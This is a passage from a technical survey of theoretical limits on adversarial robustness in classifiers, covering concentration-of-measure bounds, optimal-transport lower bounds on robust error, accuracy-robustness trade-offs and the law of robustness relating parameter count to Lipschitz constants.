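In latent space, the bound is exact for a classifier whose two regions are half-spaces, but classifiers with fragmented regions can be far less robust. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard of unit cells with two alternating labels. In a latent space of dimension d = 100, a step of 0.01 can change the label of at least 63% of inputs, compared with 0.8% for half-spaces.

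The perturbed images in the proof are all outputs of the generator. Attackers can use any image, but Fawzi and colleagues show that this lowers the limit by at most a factor of two. They modify the classifier so that it replaces each incoming image with the nearest image the generator can produce, then classifies that one. If changing the label within the generator's range takes a perturbation of size r, the triangle inequality implies that the modified classifier withstands arbitrary perturbations up to r/2.

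A similar argument gives perturbations that work on two classifiers at once. If the classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images, and no label covers more than 1/2 − δ of them, the guarantee falls by only 2δ. With δ = 2% and η = 3L, at least 94% of images each have a single perturbation that changes both classifiers' answers.

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the bound for generators with d = 100, trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). The table shows the perturbation size that suffices for a quarter of the images, as a share of the typical length of a latent vector or an image. The SVHN classifier is ResNet-101, a standard deep network. The CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on perturbed images (adversarial training).

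| Where the change takes place | SVHN: bound | SVHN: classifier | CIFAR-10: bound | CIFAR-10: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 1.6% | 0.66% | 1.6% | 0.36% |
| Image, within the generator's range | 36% | 3.1% | 10% | 0.83% |
| Image, any change | 36% | 1.4% | 10% | 0.20% |

In latent space the classifiers come within a factor of about two to five of the limit. In image space the smallest perturbations that change the classification are 26 and 50 times smaller than the bound, so the bound explains little of the observed fragility. Most of this gap comes from the smoothness assumption, which has to allow for the directions in which the generator stretches most. The image-space figures are also estimates rather than proven limits, because Fawzi and colleagues searched for the largest stretch by gradient descent from 100 random latent vectors. If the search missed a steeper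 direction, the true bound is higher than the table shows.

The theorem also implies that if small perturbations cannot fool people, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space. One possible explanation is that there are gaps between kinds of image. A continuous generator can turn one image into any other through a series of tiny changes, but the theorem also allows generators that jump between images. For these, it does not guarantee that perturbations smaller than the largest jump can fool a classifier.

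### A bounded density on the unit cube

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a bound that needs no generator. It represents each image as a list of N numbers between 0 and 1, which is a point in an N-dimensional cube. The images of each true class follow a probability density on this cube, and U is the density's maximum value. U is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube and 100 for a class spread evenly over a hundredth of it.

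They use the corrupted-instance definition. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. With probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε. (The preprint prints 2π in the exponent, but its own isoperimetric inequality gives π.)

The proof applies Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector, which produces a uniformly random point in the cube. Since Φ has slope at most 1/√(2π), a step of length √(2π)·ε between Gaussian vectors becomes a step of at most ε in the cube, so the Gaussian inequality also applies to the cube. The part of the cube with other labels has volume at least one half, so expanding it by ε leaves at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube uncovered. Safe images must lie in this uncovered part. No part of the cube can hold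 more of the class's probability than U times its volume, which gives the formula.

At ε = 1 the uncovered volume is at most 0.69%, so with U = 1 at least 99.3% of the class is misclassified or attackable. At least half of the class is misclassified even without an attack, because with U = 1 the class is spread evenly over the whole cube while its label covers at most half of it. Perfect accuracy is possible only if the class fits into half of the cube, which requires U to be at least 2. With U = 2 the bound is still 98.6%.

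The bound at ε = 1 is vacuous once U exceeds 145, which happens easily in high dimensions. For example, if a class fills a smaller cube with sides of 0.99, then U = 0.99^(−N), which exceeds 145 when there are 496 or more coordinates. The table shows how large a perturbation must be for the formula to give a probability above zero.

| Region that the class fills evenly | U | Bound at ε = 1 | ε at which the bound exceeds zero |
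|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cube, any N | 1 | 99.3% | 0.15 |
| Half of the cube, any N | 2 | 98.6% | 0.26 |
| Cube with sides 0.99, N = 784 | about 2,600 | empty | 1.35 |
| Cube with sides 0.99, N = 150,528 | about 10^657 | empty | 22 |
| Cube with sides 0.5, N = 150,528 | 2^150,528 | empty | 182 |

Two random points in the cube of 150,528 dimensions are about 158 apart, so the perturbations in the last row are larger than the difference between two unrelated images. If U = e^(κN) for some constant κ, the bound is vacuous until ε reaches about √(κN/π). This threshold grows in proportion to √N, as does the cube's diagonal, so the formula no longer shows that the necessary perturbation becomes negligible relative to the image as N grows.

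A simple example, not in the paper, confirms that the loss is not an artefact of the proof. Suppose all coordinates lie between 0 and 0.4 in one class and between 0.6 and 1 in the other, so U = 2.5^N. A classifier that checks whether the average coordinate is above 0.5 makes no mistakes. An image from either class must move a Euclidean distance of at least 0.1√N, or about 39 for N = 150,528, to change the classifier's answer.

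If the images lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to every pixel before attacking the image, which makes U finite. The theorem then applies, but its bound is often too weak to be useful. For example, adding noise of up to 0.01 in either direction to each pixel of a single fixed image gives a density of 50^N. The smallest useful ε is then about 1.1√N, which is longer than the cube's diagonal.

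High resolution alone doesn't make images fragile. Shafahi and colleagues prove this by imagining each pixel of a handwritten digit enlarged into a b-by-b block of identical pixels. Every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to changes of size ε with a certain probability if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of size bε with the same probability. This holds because a classifier for either size can be used on the other by copying each pixel into a block or averaging each block into a pixel. Enlarging multiplies an image's Euclidean length by b, so the relative size of the perturbation stays the same. They conclude that vulnerability depends on how widely a class spreads, and they support this with tests on real images.

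The formula for p = 2 also applies to larger p, including p = ∞. But for p = ∞, only per-pixel changes well below 1 are interesting, and the formula is weak for such small ε even when U is modest. A separate bound for p = 0 uses Talagrand's inequality, a concentration result for independent coordinates. With probability at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/N), a random image from the class is either misclassified already or can be made so by changing at most k values. For a class that evenly fills half of the cube, with N = 150,528 and k = 584, this probability is at least 58%, compared with at least 97.7% from the counting bound. The weaker bound also covers classes with an uneven density, provided that U is small.

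A classifier that can answer "don't know" need not meet the condition on volume, since its real labels may cover very little of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues note that attackers could still push images into the "don't know" region. That would stop the classifier from working, but might be less harmful than a confident wrong label.

### Random bit strings

The main result from Diochnos and colleagues, given in the first section, is that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of uniformly random N-bit strings, half of all strings are within about 1.17√N bit flips of an error.

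The theorem behind this number applies the isoperimetric inequality for bit strings to the error region. The proof adds one flip at a time and uses a lower bound on the number of new strings that each flip reaches. For large N, the number of flips that suffices to raise the share of vulnerable strings from q, the original error rate, to q′ is about

(√N / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(q′) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

For q′ = 1/2, reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million only doubles the number of flips, from 1.17√N to 2.38√N. On strings of 10,000 bits, half of all inputs are still within 238 flips of an error by the more accurate classifier. Diochnos and colleagues also prove a version with larger constants that holds for every N without the bell-curve approximation. Starting from an error rate of 1%, it gives 1.52√N flips to reach 50% and 3.04√N to reach 99%.

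These results hold only if the error rate does not shrink too quickly as N grows. If a classifier is wrong on just one string, a typical input is about N/2 flips away from that string.

### All concentrated spaces

Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that the argument doesn't depend on knowing which sets grow most slowly. It only needs an upper bound on the concentration function α(b), the largest share of probability that can remain more than b away from a set holding at least half of it. Their theorem has two steps:

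- If the error rate is above α(b₁), more than half of all inputs are within distance b₁ of an error.
- All but a share α(b₂) of inputs are then within distance b₁ + b₂ of an error.

For the first step, suppose that at most half of the probability lies within b₁ of an error. The remaining inputs then hold at least half, so expanding them by b₁ covers all but a share of at most α(b₁). This expansion contains no errors, so the error rate is at most α(b₁), which contradicts the assumption that it is larger. The set of inputs within b₁ of an error must therefore hold more than half of the probability, and the second step expands this set again.

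Mahloujifar and colleagues list many familiar spaces that are concentrated in this way, including spheres, Gaussian vectors, the unit cube and random permutations. Their examples are normal Lévy families, in which α(b) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²N) for constants k₁ and k₂, with distances scaled so that two typical inputs are about 1 apart. If the error rate is constant, perturbations of order 1/√N are enough to cause misclassification. Under Hamming distance, typical distances grow like N, so this corresponds to changing on the order of √N coordinates.

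Product distributions, in which the coordinates are independent, give the widest extension of the result for bits. The coordinates need not be bits, and each can follow its own distribution. Talagrand's inequality implies that if a set has probability q, all but a share γ of inputs are within

√(N · ln(1/(qγ)))

changed coordinates of it. With q = γ = 1%, this is 3.03√N, or about 303 changes for N = 10,000. The sharper calculation for uniform bits gives 234, so the price of allowing any product distribution is small.

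A random graph whose edges appear independently also has a product distribution, even if some edges are much more likely than others. But for a graph with as many nodes as the Cora citation network, 3.03√N is about 5,800 changed pairs, more than the number of links in Cora.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend strongly on each other, so the product result does not apply to photographs. Concentration also fails when two equally likely classes lie more than b apart, because expanding one class by b then includes no inputs from the other, and α(b) is 1/2. The theorem then covers only classifiers that are wrong more than half the time. One remedy is to apply the theorem to each class separately, much as Gilmer and colleagues treat each sphere. This requires the inputs within a class to be concentrated and the classifier to make some errors on that class.

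The independence assumption suits training sets better than images, because researchers commonly treat the m training examples as independent draws, however complicated each example is. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this assumption to study attackers who tamper with the training data. Suppose a deterministic training procedure has a 1% chance, over the draw of the training set, of producing a model that mislabels a particular test input. An attacker who can see the whole training set can raise this chance to 99% by replacing at most about 3.03√m examples, all with correctly labelled ones. For m = 50,000, that is 679 examples, or 1.4%. The theorem shows that suitable replacements exist but gives no fast method for finding them.

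### Which bounds need a classifier that makes mistakes

Bounds that use the error-region definition don't apply to perfect classifiers. The generator and cube bounds do apply, but their definitions can count a correct change of answer as a failure, as the first section showed. Either bound shows a flaw in the classifier only if the perturbation is too small to change the true label, which is a separate assumption about the data.

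| Result | Assumed inputs | Distance | Definition | Condition on the classifier | Needs some clean error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Euclidean | Error region | Error rate q on the sphere, at most 1/2 | Yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator fed with bell-curve noise | Any norm on images | Prediction change | No label covers more than half of the generated images (for the simple formula) | No |
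| Shafahi and colleagues | Density of at most U on the unit cube | p-norm, or number of changed values | Corrupted instance | The class's label covers at most half of the cube | No |
| Diochnos and colleagues | Uniform bit strings | Hamming | Error region | Error rate q above zero | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution, including products | The distance in which the inputs are concentrated | Error region | Error rate above α(b₁) | Yes |

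## Limits that come from overlap between the classes

Suppose an attacker can turn a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 into the same third picture without exceeding the budget either time. A classifier gives the third picture a single label, so the attack succeeds on at least one of the two originals. This argument does not rely on concentration, and it applies even to classifiers that make no mistakes on unperturbed inputs. It uses the corrupted-instance definition, in which the original's label is the correct one. Counting the pairs that an attacker can merge gives a lower bound on the robust error, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy.

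### Robust error as a matching problem

Six equally likely inputs lie on a line, with class A at 0, 2 and 5 and class B at 3, 6 and 9. An attacker with a budget of 1 can move two inputs to the same point if they are at most 2 apart. If the two inputs belong to different classes, the classifier must get at least one of them wrong. This applies to 2 and 3, and separately to 5 and 6, so every classifier gets at least two of the six inputs wrong under attack. A classifier that answers A below 4 and B from 4 upwards gets only 3 and 5 wrong, so the lowest possible robust error is exactly one third. Without an attacker, a classifier with more thresholds would get all six right.

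The pairing bound is always exact for finite sets of equally likely inputs. The inputs form a graph with an edge between every two inputs of opposite classes that the attacker can merge. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the largest number of edges with no shared endpoint equals the smallest number of inputs that together touch every edge. A classifier can accept errors on those inputs, here 3 and 5. The attacker can't merge any two of the remaining inputs from opposite classes, so the classifier can correctly label everything the attacker can turn them into.

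Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extend this to any two equally likely classes. A coupling replaces the pairing: it is a joint distribution over pairs, with one member following each class's distribution. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can merge its members and 1 if not. Let D be the lowest average cost of any coupling, a quantity known as an optimal transport cost. Then

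lowest robust error = ½(1 − D).

In the example, two of the three pairs add nothing to D, so D is 1/3 and the error is again 1/3. With no attacker, the formula gives the Bayes classifier's ordinary error.

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a short proof that the limit from pairing can be reached when the budget is defined by a distance. The proof uses a classifier that answers 1 at every point within ε of a chosen set S and 0 elsewhere. No attack succeeds on a class-1 input in S, and the only class-0 inputs that can be misclassified are those within 2ε of S. If p₁ and p₀ are the two classes' distributions and S_2ε is S expanded by 2ε, the robust error is at most ½(1 − p₁(S) + p₀(S_2ε)). Strassen's theorem, a standard result on couplings, implies that the best choice of S makes p₁(S) − p₀(S_2ε) as large as D, so this bound matches the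 limit from pairing.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) proves a similar lower bound for general attack rules, including erasing pixels. When the attacker can move each point by at most a distance ε, this bound counts only pairs of points within ε of each other. It is valid but weaker than a bound that counts pairs up to 2ε apart, which the attacker can make identical by moving both points.

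### Two Gaussian classes

Let the two classes follow bell curves in N dimensions with means +μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction, and let the attacker make changes of Euclidean length up to ε. If ‖μ‖ is the length of μ, Pydi and Jog's result gives a lowest robust error of

1 − Φ((‖μ‖ − ε)/σ)

for ε below ‖μ‖, and ½ for any larger budget. To see why, let the attacker shift every input by ε towards the other class's mean. This leaves two bell curves whose means are each ‖μ‖ − ε from the midpoint, and the best possible test confuses them at exactly this rate. A flat cut halfway between the original means achieves the same error, since it fails only on inputs that start on the wrong side or within ε of the cut. For ‖μ‖ = 3σ the formula gives these values:

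| Budget | Robust error of the halfway cut | Lowest robust error of any classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| σ | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2σ | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2.5σ | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 3σ | 50% | 50% |
| 4σ | 84.1% | 50% |

For every budget up to 3σ, the halfway cut is the robust Bayes classifier, meaning it has the lowest robust error. For larger budgets, it has a higher robust error than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

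The formula does not include the number of dimensions, N. With N = 10,000 and σ = 1, a typical input has length 100, so a change of 3% of its length reduces every classifier to chance accuracy. This happens because the means are only 6 apart, and the same change would be harmless if they were 60 apart.

A cruder bound uses only the average distance W between the members of each pair. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of pairs more than 2ε apart is at most W/(2ε), so the robust error is at least ½(1 − W/(2ε)). For the Gaussian classes, W is 6σ, so at a budget of 4σ this lower bound is only 12.5%, while the true minimum error is 50%. Pydi and Jog note that such bounds are often too loose to use.

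### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In the Gaussian example, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the two can differ when the attacker's distance doesn't match the spread of the data. Suppose the attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε (a p = ∞ budget). If both class means in a coordinate are within ε of zero, the attacker can move them to zero, which makes that coordinate useless. The robust Bayes classifier ignores these coordinates, even though they help on unperturbed inputs.

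Their formula can be applied to an example not in the paper, in which σ is 1, one coordinate has means of ±2, 400 coordinates have means of ±0.15, and the budget is 0.15.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate: weights every coordinate by its mean | 0.016% | 15% |
| Most robust: uses only the strong coordinate | 2.3% | 3.2% |

With a Euclidean budget, a conflict can arise when the coordinates have different variances. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the robust Bayes classifier for a shared covariance matrix Σ. Its weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is zero without an attacker and rises with the budget. This formula in effect adds variance τ in every direction, so the classifier relies less on directions whose main advantage is low variance.

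In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a starker conflict between accuracy and robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and otherwise equals −y. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sign of the average of all the weak features matches it 99.9% of the time.

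An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can make the weak features follow exactly the distribution of the opposite class. Any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. The classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

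To prove this, let u be the probability that the classifier predicts the class opposite to the one the weak features come from when the strong feature agrees with the weak ones, and let v be the same probability when it disagrees. Without an attack, the weak features come from the correct class, so the error is pu + (1 − p)v, which is at most δ. Under attack, they come from the wrong class, so the classifier is right only when it predicts the opposite class. The strong feature is still correct with probability p, but it now disagrees with the weak features when it is correct, so the robust accuracy is at most pv + (1 − p)u. Since p is at least ½, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the original error.

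Half that budget, 0.03, is enough to remove the benefit of the weak features, because the attacker can shift their means to zero in both classes. Only the strong feature then separates the classes, so the lowest robust error is 5% for any budget from 0.03 up to 1. A budget of 0.06 makes relying on the weak features harmful.

Tsipras and colleagues also saw a loss of accuracy on real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard network classified 92.2% of unmodified test images correctly, but none when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under these changes to 41.9% but lowered accuracy on unmodified images to 79.6%. They suggest that this loss may be inevitable even with unlimited data.

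### Separated classes

If every two inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, the attacker can't turn any two of them into the same input, so D is 1 and the lowest robust error is zero. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that achieves this by giving each input the label of the nearest class. This works because a perturbed input is at most ε from its own class and more than ε from any other. Building the classifier requires knowing exactly which inputs each class contains, and a training set doesn't provide that information.

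Yang and colleagues measured the separation in four image datasets, using the largest change to any pixel value as the distance.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

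The study excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. All four distances between classes exceed twice the budget, so the study concludes that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification and attributes it to current training methods. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network in the study's main comparison withstood the attack on about 91% of training images but only 49% of test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

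Yang and colleagues' measurements are weaker evidence than they appear, because in high dimensions samples can be far apart even when their distributions overlap. Tsipras and colleagues' construction would pass the same test, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict in it. By a calculation made here, in a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest two inputs with different labels would differ by about 4 in some feature, while twice the budget is 0.12. Images are not independent noise, so this doesn't show that image classes overlap, but a sample with no close pairs can't rule it out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not distributions. Better evidence would have to concern the distributions themselves, for instance whether they are localised, with most of their probability in a tiny region.

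The same caution applies when researchers compute D from data. Bhagoji and colleagues matched 2,000 training images from each of two classes, such as handwritten 3s and 7s, under a Euclidean budget. Adversarially trained networks had higher robust error than the computed minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew. That minimum is exact for those 4,000 images but may be far too low for new ones. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed to estimate D reliably grows exponentially with the dimension.

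### Changes that alter the true label

Another reply is that a change to an input shouldn't count as an attack if it also changes the correct answer. Suppose a classifier must decide whether a graph is connected, and the input is equally likely to be any of the eight graphs on three numbered nodes. The four graphs with two or three edges are connected, and the other four are not. If the attacker can add or delete one edge, the eight graphs can be split into four pairs, each with one connected and one unconnected graph that the attacker can turn into the same graph. The lowest robust error is therefore 50%. The perfect classifier has a robust error of 75%, because one edit can change its answer on six of the eight graphs.

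All six of those changed answers are correct for the edited graph, so the error-region definition doesn't count them as failures. Limiting the attacker to edits that preserve the true label has a similar effect. Dai and colleagues did this when they attacked a component-counting model. Under this limit, graphs of different classes can't be edited into the same graph, so D is 1. A no-trade-off theorem for single nodes of a graph builds on the same idea.

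This reply works only if every input has a true label, but in Tsipras and colleagues' construction any set of features can occur with either label. If we define the true label as the more likely one, the Bayes classifier is right about every perturbed input by definition, but shifting each feature by 0.06 then usually changes the true label. It is hard to accept that an invisible change to a photograph could do this, though an edit that disconnects a graph easily could.

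### Discrete inputs

The matching argument uses only two distributions and a rule for which inputs the attacker can reach, so it applies directly to bit strings and graphs. An attacker who can flip up to k bits can make two strings identical exactly when they differ in at most 2k positions, by flipping up to k bits in each. A computer can find the best matching when the set of possible inputs is small. Large graphs have far too many possible inputs to list, but any explicit coupling still gives a lower bound on the robust error.

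As an example calculated for this report, suppose graphs on 100 numbered nodes belong to two equally likely classes. Each of the 4,950 node pairs independently has an edge with probability 5% in the sparse class and 6% in the dense class. A classifier that counts edges has an error of about 6% on unaltered graphs. Adding each missing edge to a random sparse graph with probability 1/95 gives a random dense graph, so each sparse graph can be paired with a dense one. The two graphs differ by 49.5 edges on average, and by at most 64 in about 98% of pairs. In those pairs, an attacker who can change 32 node pairs in either graph can turn both into the same graph. Any classifier mislabels that shared graph for one of the two classes, so its robust error is at least about 49%. The 32 changes equal about 13% of the edges in a typical sparse graph.

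The result depends on both the distance and the edits the attacker is allowed to make. If every edit must delete one edge and add another, two graphs with different numbers of edges can never become the same graph, however few node pairs they differ in. Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem covers this case because it depends on whether the attacker can turn two inputs into the same input. Against this attacker, a classifier that counts edges still has an error of about 6%, however many edits the attacker makes.

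## Limits set by model size, training data and architecture

Training may fail to produce a robust classifier even when one exists. For the two concentric spheres, a simple rule based on distance from the center is robust, but the trained network was not. A model may have too few parameters to fit its data smoothly, or the training examples may not contain enough information to learn a robust classifier. Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may take too much computation.

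### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model with too few parameters must have a large Lipschitz constant if it fits noisy data closely. The Lipschitz constant L is the maximum rate at which the model's output score changes with its input. If the score at an input is +1, it stays positive under every input change of Euclidean length below 1/L, so a smaller L guarantees robustness to larger changes.

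Take m training examples with N coordinates each, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1, and a model with P parameters. With high probability over the training set, every setting of the parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise level has

L ≥ √(mN/P), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

With one parameter per training example, the Lipschitz constant L is at least of order √N, where N is the input dimension. Keeping L constant takes about mN parameters for m examples, which is N times as many as fitting the data usually requires.

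The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- *Label noise.* The labels must be partly random even when the input is known. Let σ² be the average variance of the label given the input. The law applies to models whose mean squared training error is below σ² by some margin γ. For example, if the true labels are ±1 and a random 10% of them are flipped, the best guess is 0.8 or −0.8, and its error is 0.36. A model with a clearly lower training error has memorised some of the flips. Without noise, the true rule might itself be smooth and within the model's reach, so no such law could hold.
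- *Isoperimetry.* For some constant c, a function with Lipschitz constant L may differ from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−Nt²/(2cL²)). This form of concentration of measure holds for the bell-curve, sphere and cube inputs of the earlier bounds, and the theorem also allows mixtures of a moderate number of such distributions.
- *Bounded parameters.* No parameter may be larger than a polynomial in m and N, and a small change to the parameters must change the outputs only slightly. Otherwise a single number could encode a whole dataset in its digits. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable number, as large as 2^(2^N), that fits at least three quarters of the random labels on up to 2^N/100 points. Its Lipschitz constant grows only like N^1.5.

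The proof starts with a single function f, chosen before the data are drawn, and labels that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of f is at least 1 away from one of these two values, say +1. By isoperimetry, f reaches +1 on a random input with probability at most 2·exp(−N/(2cL²)). About half of the m examples have the label +1, and f must reach +1 on all of them to fit the data. Ignoring the factor of 2, the probability that it does is at most about exp(−mN/(4cL²)).

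For K such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most K times the probability for a single function. This bound is tiny unless ln K is at least about mN/(4cL²). Rearranging gives L ≥ √(mN/(4c·ln K)).

A network with continuous parameters can represent infinitely many functions, so Bubeck and Sellke cover the parameter space with a grid fine enough that every network's output is within γ/8 of some grid network's output on every input. If the parameter space has diameter W, and the output changes by at most J per unit of change in the parameters, (1 + 60WJ/γ)^P grid points are enough. With K as the number of grid points, ln K is P times a logarithm, which gives the law. Any network that fits the data has a grid neighbour that fits almost as well, and the argument for K functions applies to that neighbour. For approximate fits, the proof shows that a training error below σ²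 − γ requires the outputs to correlate with the label noise, which isoperimetry makes unlikely for any fixed smooth function.

The grid is unnecessary for a network stored in a computer. If each of its P parameters takes 16 bits, there are at most 2^(16P) possible networks, so ln K is at most about 11P.

The rate √(mN/P) is tight. Random points on the unit sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart, so a function can fit the training data by placing a separate bump of radius ½ on each input, with height equal to the input's label. These bumps have slope 2 and take m(N + 1) parameters to specify. With fewer parameters, the function can first project the inputs onto P/m dimensions. This shrinks the distances between inputs by a factor of √(mN/P), so the bumps must be steeper by the same factor.

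This example also shows that a small Lipschitz constant guarantees little about new inputs, since the bump function outputs zero on almost all of them. A large constant is also inconclusive, because it measures only the function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law therefore limits a worst-case guarantee but does not show that typical inputs have adversarial examples.

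The proven constants are also weak. For a finite set of functions and c = 1, the theorem requires L to be at least about (γ/100)·√(mN/ln K). With N = 150,528, ln K = m and an exact fit to labels with 10% flips, this bound is 1.4. Two random inputs are about √2 apart, so any function that scores +1 on one and −1 on the other already needs a slope of 1.4. At realistic sizes, the law is therefore useful mainly for showing how the required L scales.

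Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the law, because the law depends only logarithmically on the original network's size. The law does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, since the model then never memorises the noise.

### What the law predicts for image datasets

MNIST has 60,000 images (m) of 784 pixels each (N), so mN is about 47 million. Because images occupy only a small part of pixel space, Bubeck and Sellke expect a smaller effective dimension to replace N. They compare this prediction with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks of different sizes to be robust on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

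| Dataset | Training images | Effective dimension assumed | Parameters predicted | Parameters in robustly trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 15 to 150 | 1 to 10 million | 0.2 to 3 million |
| ImageNet | 14 million | roughly 700 to 7,000 | 10 to 100 billion | 0.1 to 1 billion |

Bubeck and Sellke suggest from the ImageNet row that networks in 2021 may have been too small for good robust ImageNet models to exist, though they call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments limited the largest change to any pixel, not the Euclidean length of the whole change, and they measured accuracy on new images, which the law does not cover.

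The prediction also depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which gives 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed. They point out that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because a small surface behaves as if it had more dimensions. For example, a sphere of radius r in d dimensions has an effective dimension of d/r². Raising the effective dimension from 40 to 2,000 would take a radius of about 0.14. Until someone can measure the relevant dimension independently, the law can't show whether a given network is too small.

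### The law without isoperimetry

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. They keep the assumptions about noise and parameters, and allow any norm. Their lower bound is

L ≥ √(m/P), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

This loses a factor of √N. On a region of diameter Δ, the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by at most LΔ, which gives a concentration bound of 2·exp(−t²/(2Δ²L²)). The exponent no longer contains N, and the rest of the argument is much the same. Some loss is unavoidable, because inputs with N coordinates might differ in only a few of them.

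The factor of √N matters in practice. CIFAR-10 has m = 50,000 training images with N = 3,072 values each. For a network with a million parameters, √(mN/P) is about 12, whereas √(m/P) is about 0.2, which is no restriction. Wu and colleagues conclude that a number of parameters proportional to m may be enough. Their theorem allows this but does not show that such a network exists.

Wu and colleagues also prove a bound for models of any size, with L at least of order m^(1/N). When a bounded region contains enough points, some must lie close together, and a function that fits different noisy labels at neighbouring points must be steep. For MNIST at full dimension, m^(1/N) is only 1.01, and raising it to 2 would take about 10^236 images. With an effective dimension of 10, m^(1/N) would be 3. They suggest that removing training data or padding inputs with extra coordinates might help when a dataset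 is very large for its dimension, but the bound gives no reason to do either for images at full dimension.

### A version for hard labels

A classifier that outputs only +1 or −1 jumps at its boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant of the score behind the label isn't a good substitute, because halving every score halves the constant without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability, S, the average Euclidean distance from a random input to the nearest input with a different label. S is therefore the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, so it describes typical inputs and not just the place where the score is steepest.

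Their theorem covers a finite set of classifiers, with P now standing for the logarithm of their number and at least as large as m. Suppose every classifier in the set has a true error rate of at least R*, and R* is at least γ. Then, for large enough m, with high probability every classifier whose training error is at most R* − γ has

S < max{ (3K/γ)·√(cP/(mN)), √((8c/N)·ln(6K/γ)) },

where K is now an unspecified constant. The proof uses the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has Lipschitz constant 1, and its sign is the label, so isoperimetry applies to it. von Berg and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs about mN parameters to fit the data and have high stability.

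For classes of equal size, this conclusion adds little, by a calculation made for this report. If the inputs follow a bell curve with typical length 1, the isoperimetric inequality alone implies that no classifier that splits them evenly can have S above 0.80/√N, so S must shrink as N grows, however many parameters the classifier has. A flat cut through the centre reaches this limit with only N parameters. Since P is at least m, the theorem's upper bound never falls below the order of 1/√N, so it can improve on the isoperimetric limit by at most a constant factor.

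The theorem is more informative about classifiers that give almost all inputs the same label, except in small regions around noisy training examples. It could also be more informative about data in well-separated clusters, where a classifier can have high stability and still use both labels equally often. Von Berg and colleagues state that their framework extends to mixtures, which would cover such clusters.

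Networks with continuous parameters need an extra condition. For example, if the score is w·tanh(x) and w is the only parameter, changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 hardly changes the score but reverses the label of every input except zero, so a grid over the parameters does not cover the labels. Von Berg and colleagues therefore divide the average size of the score by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than S and follows a similar law.

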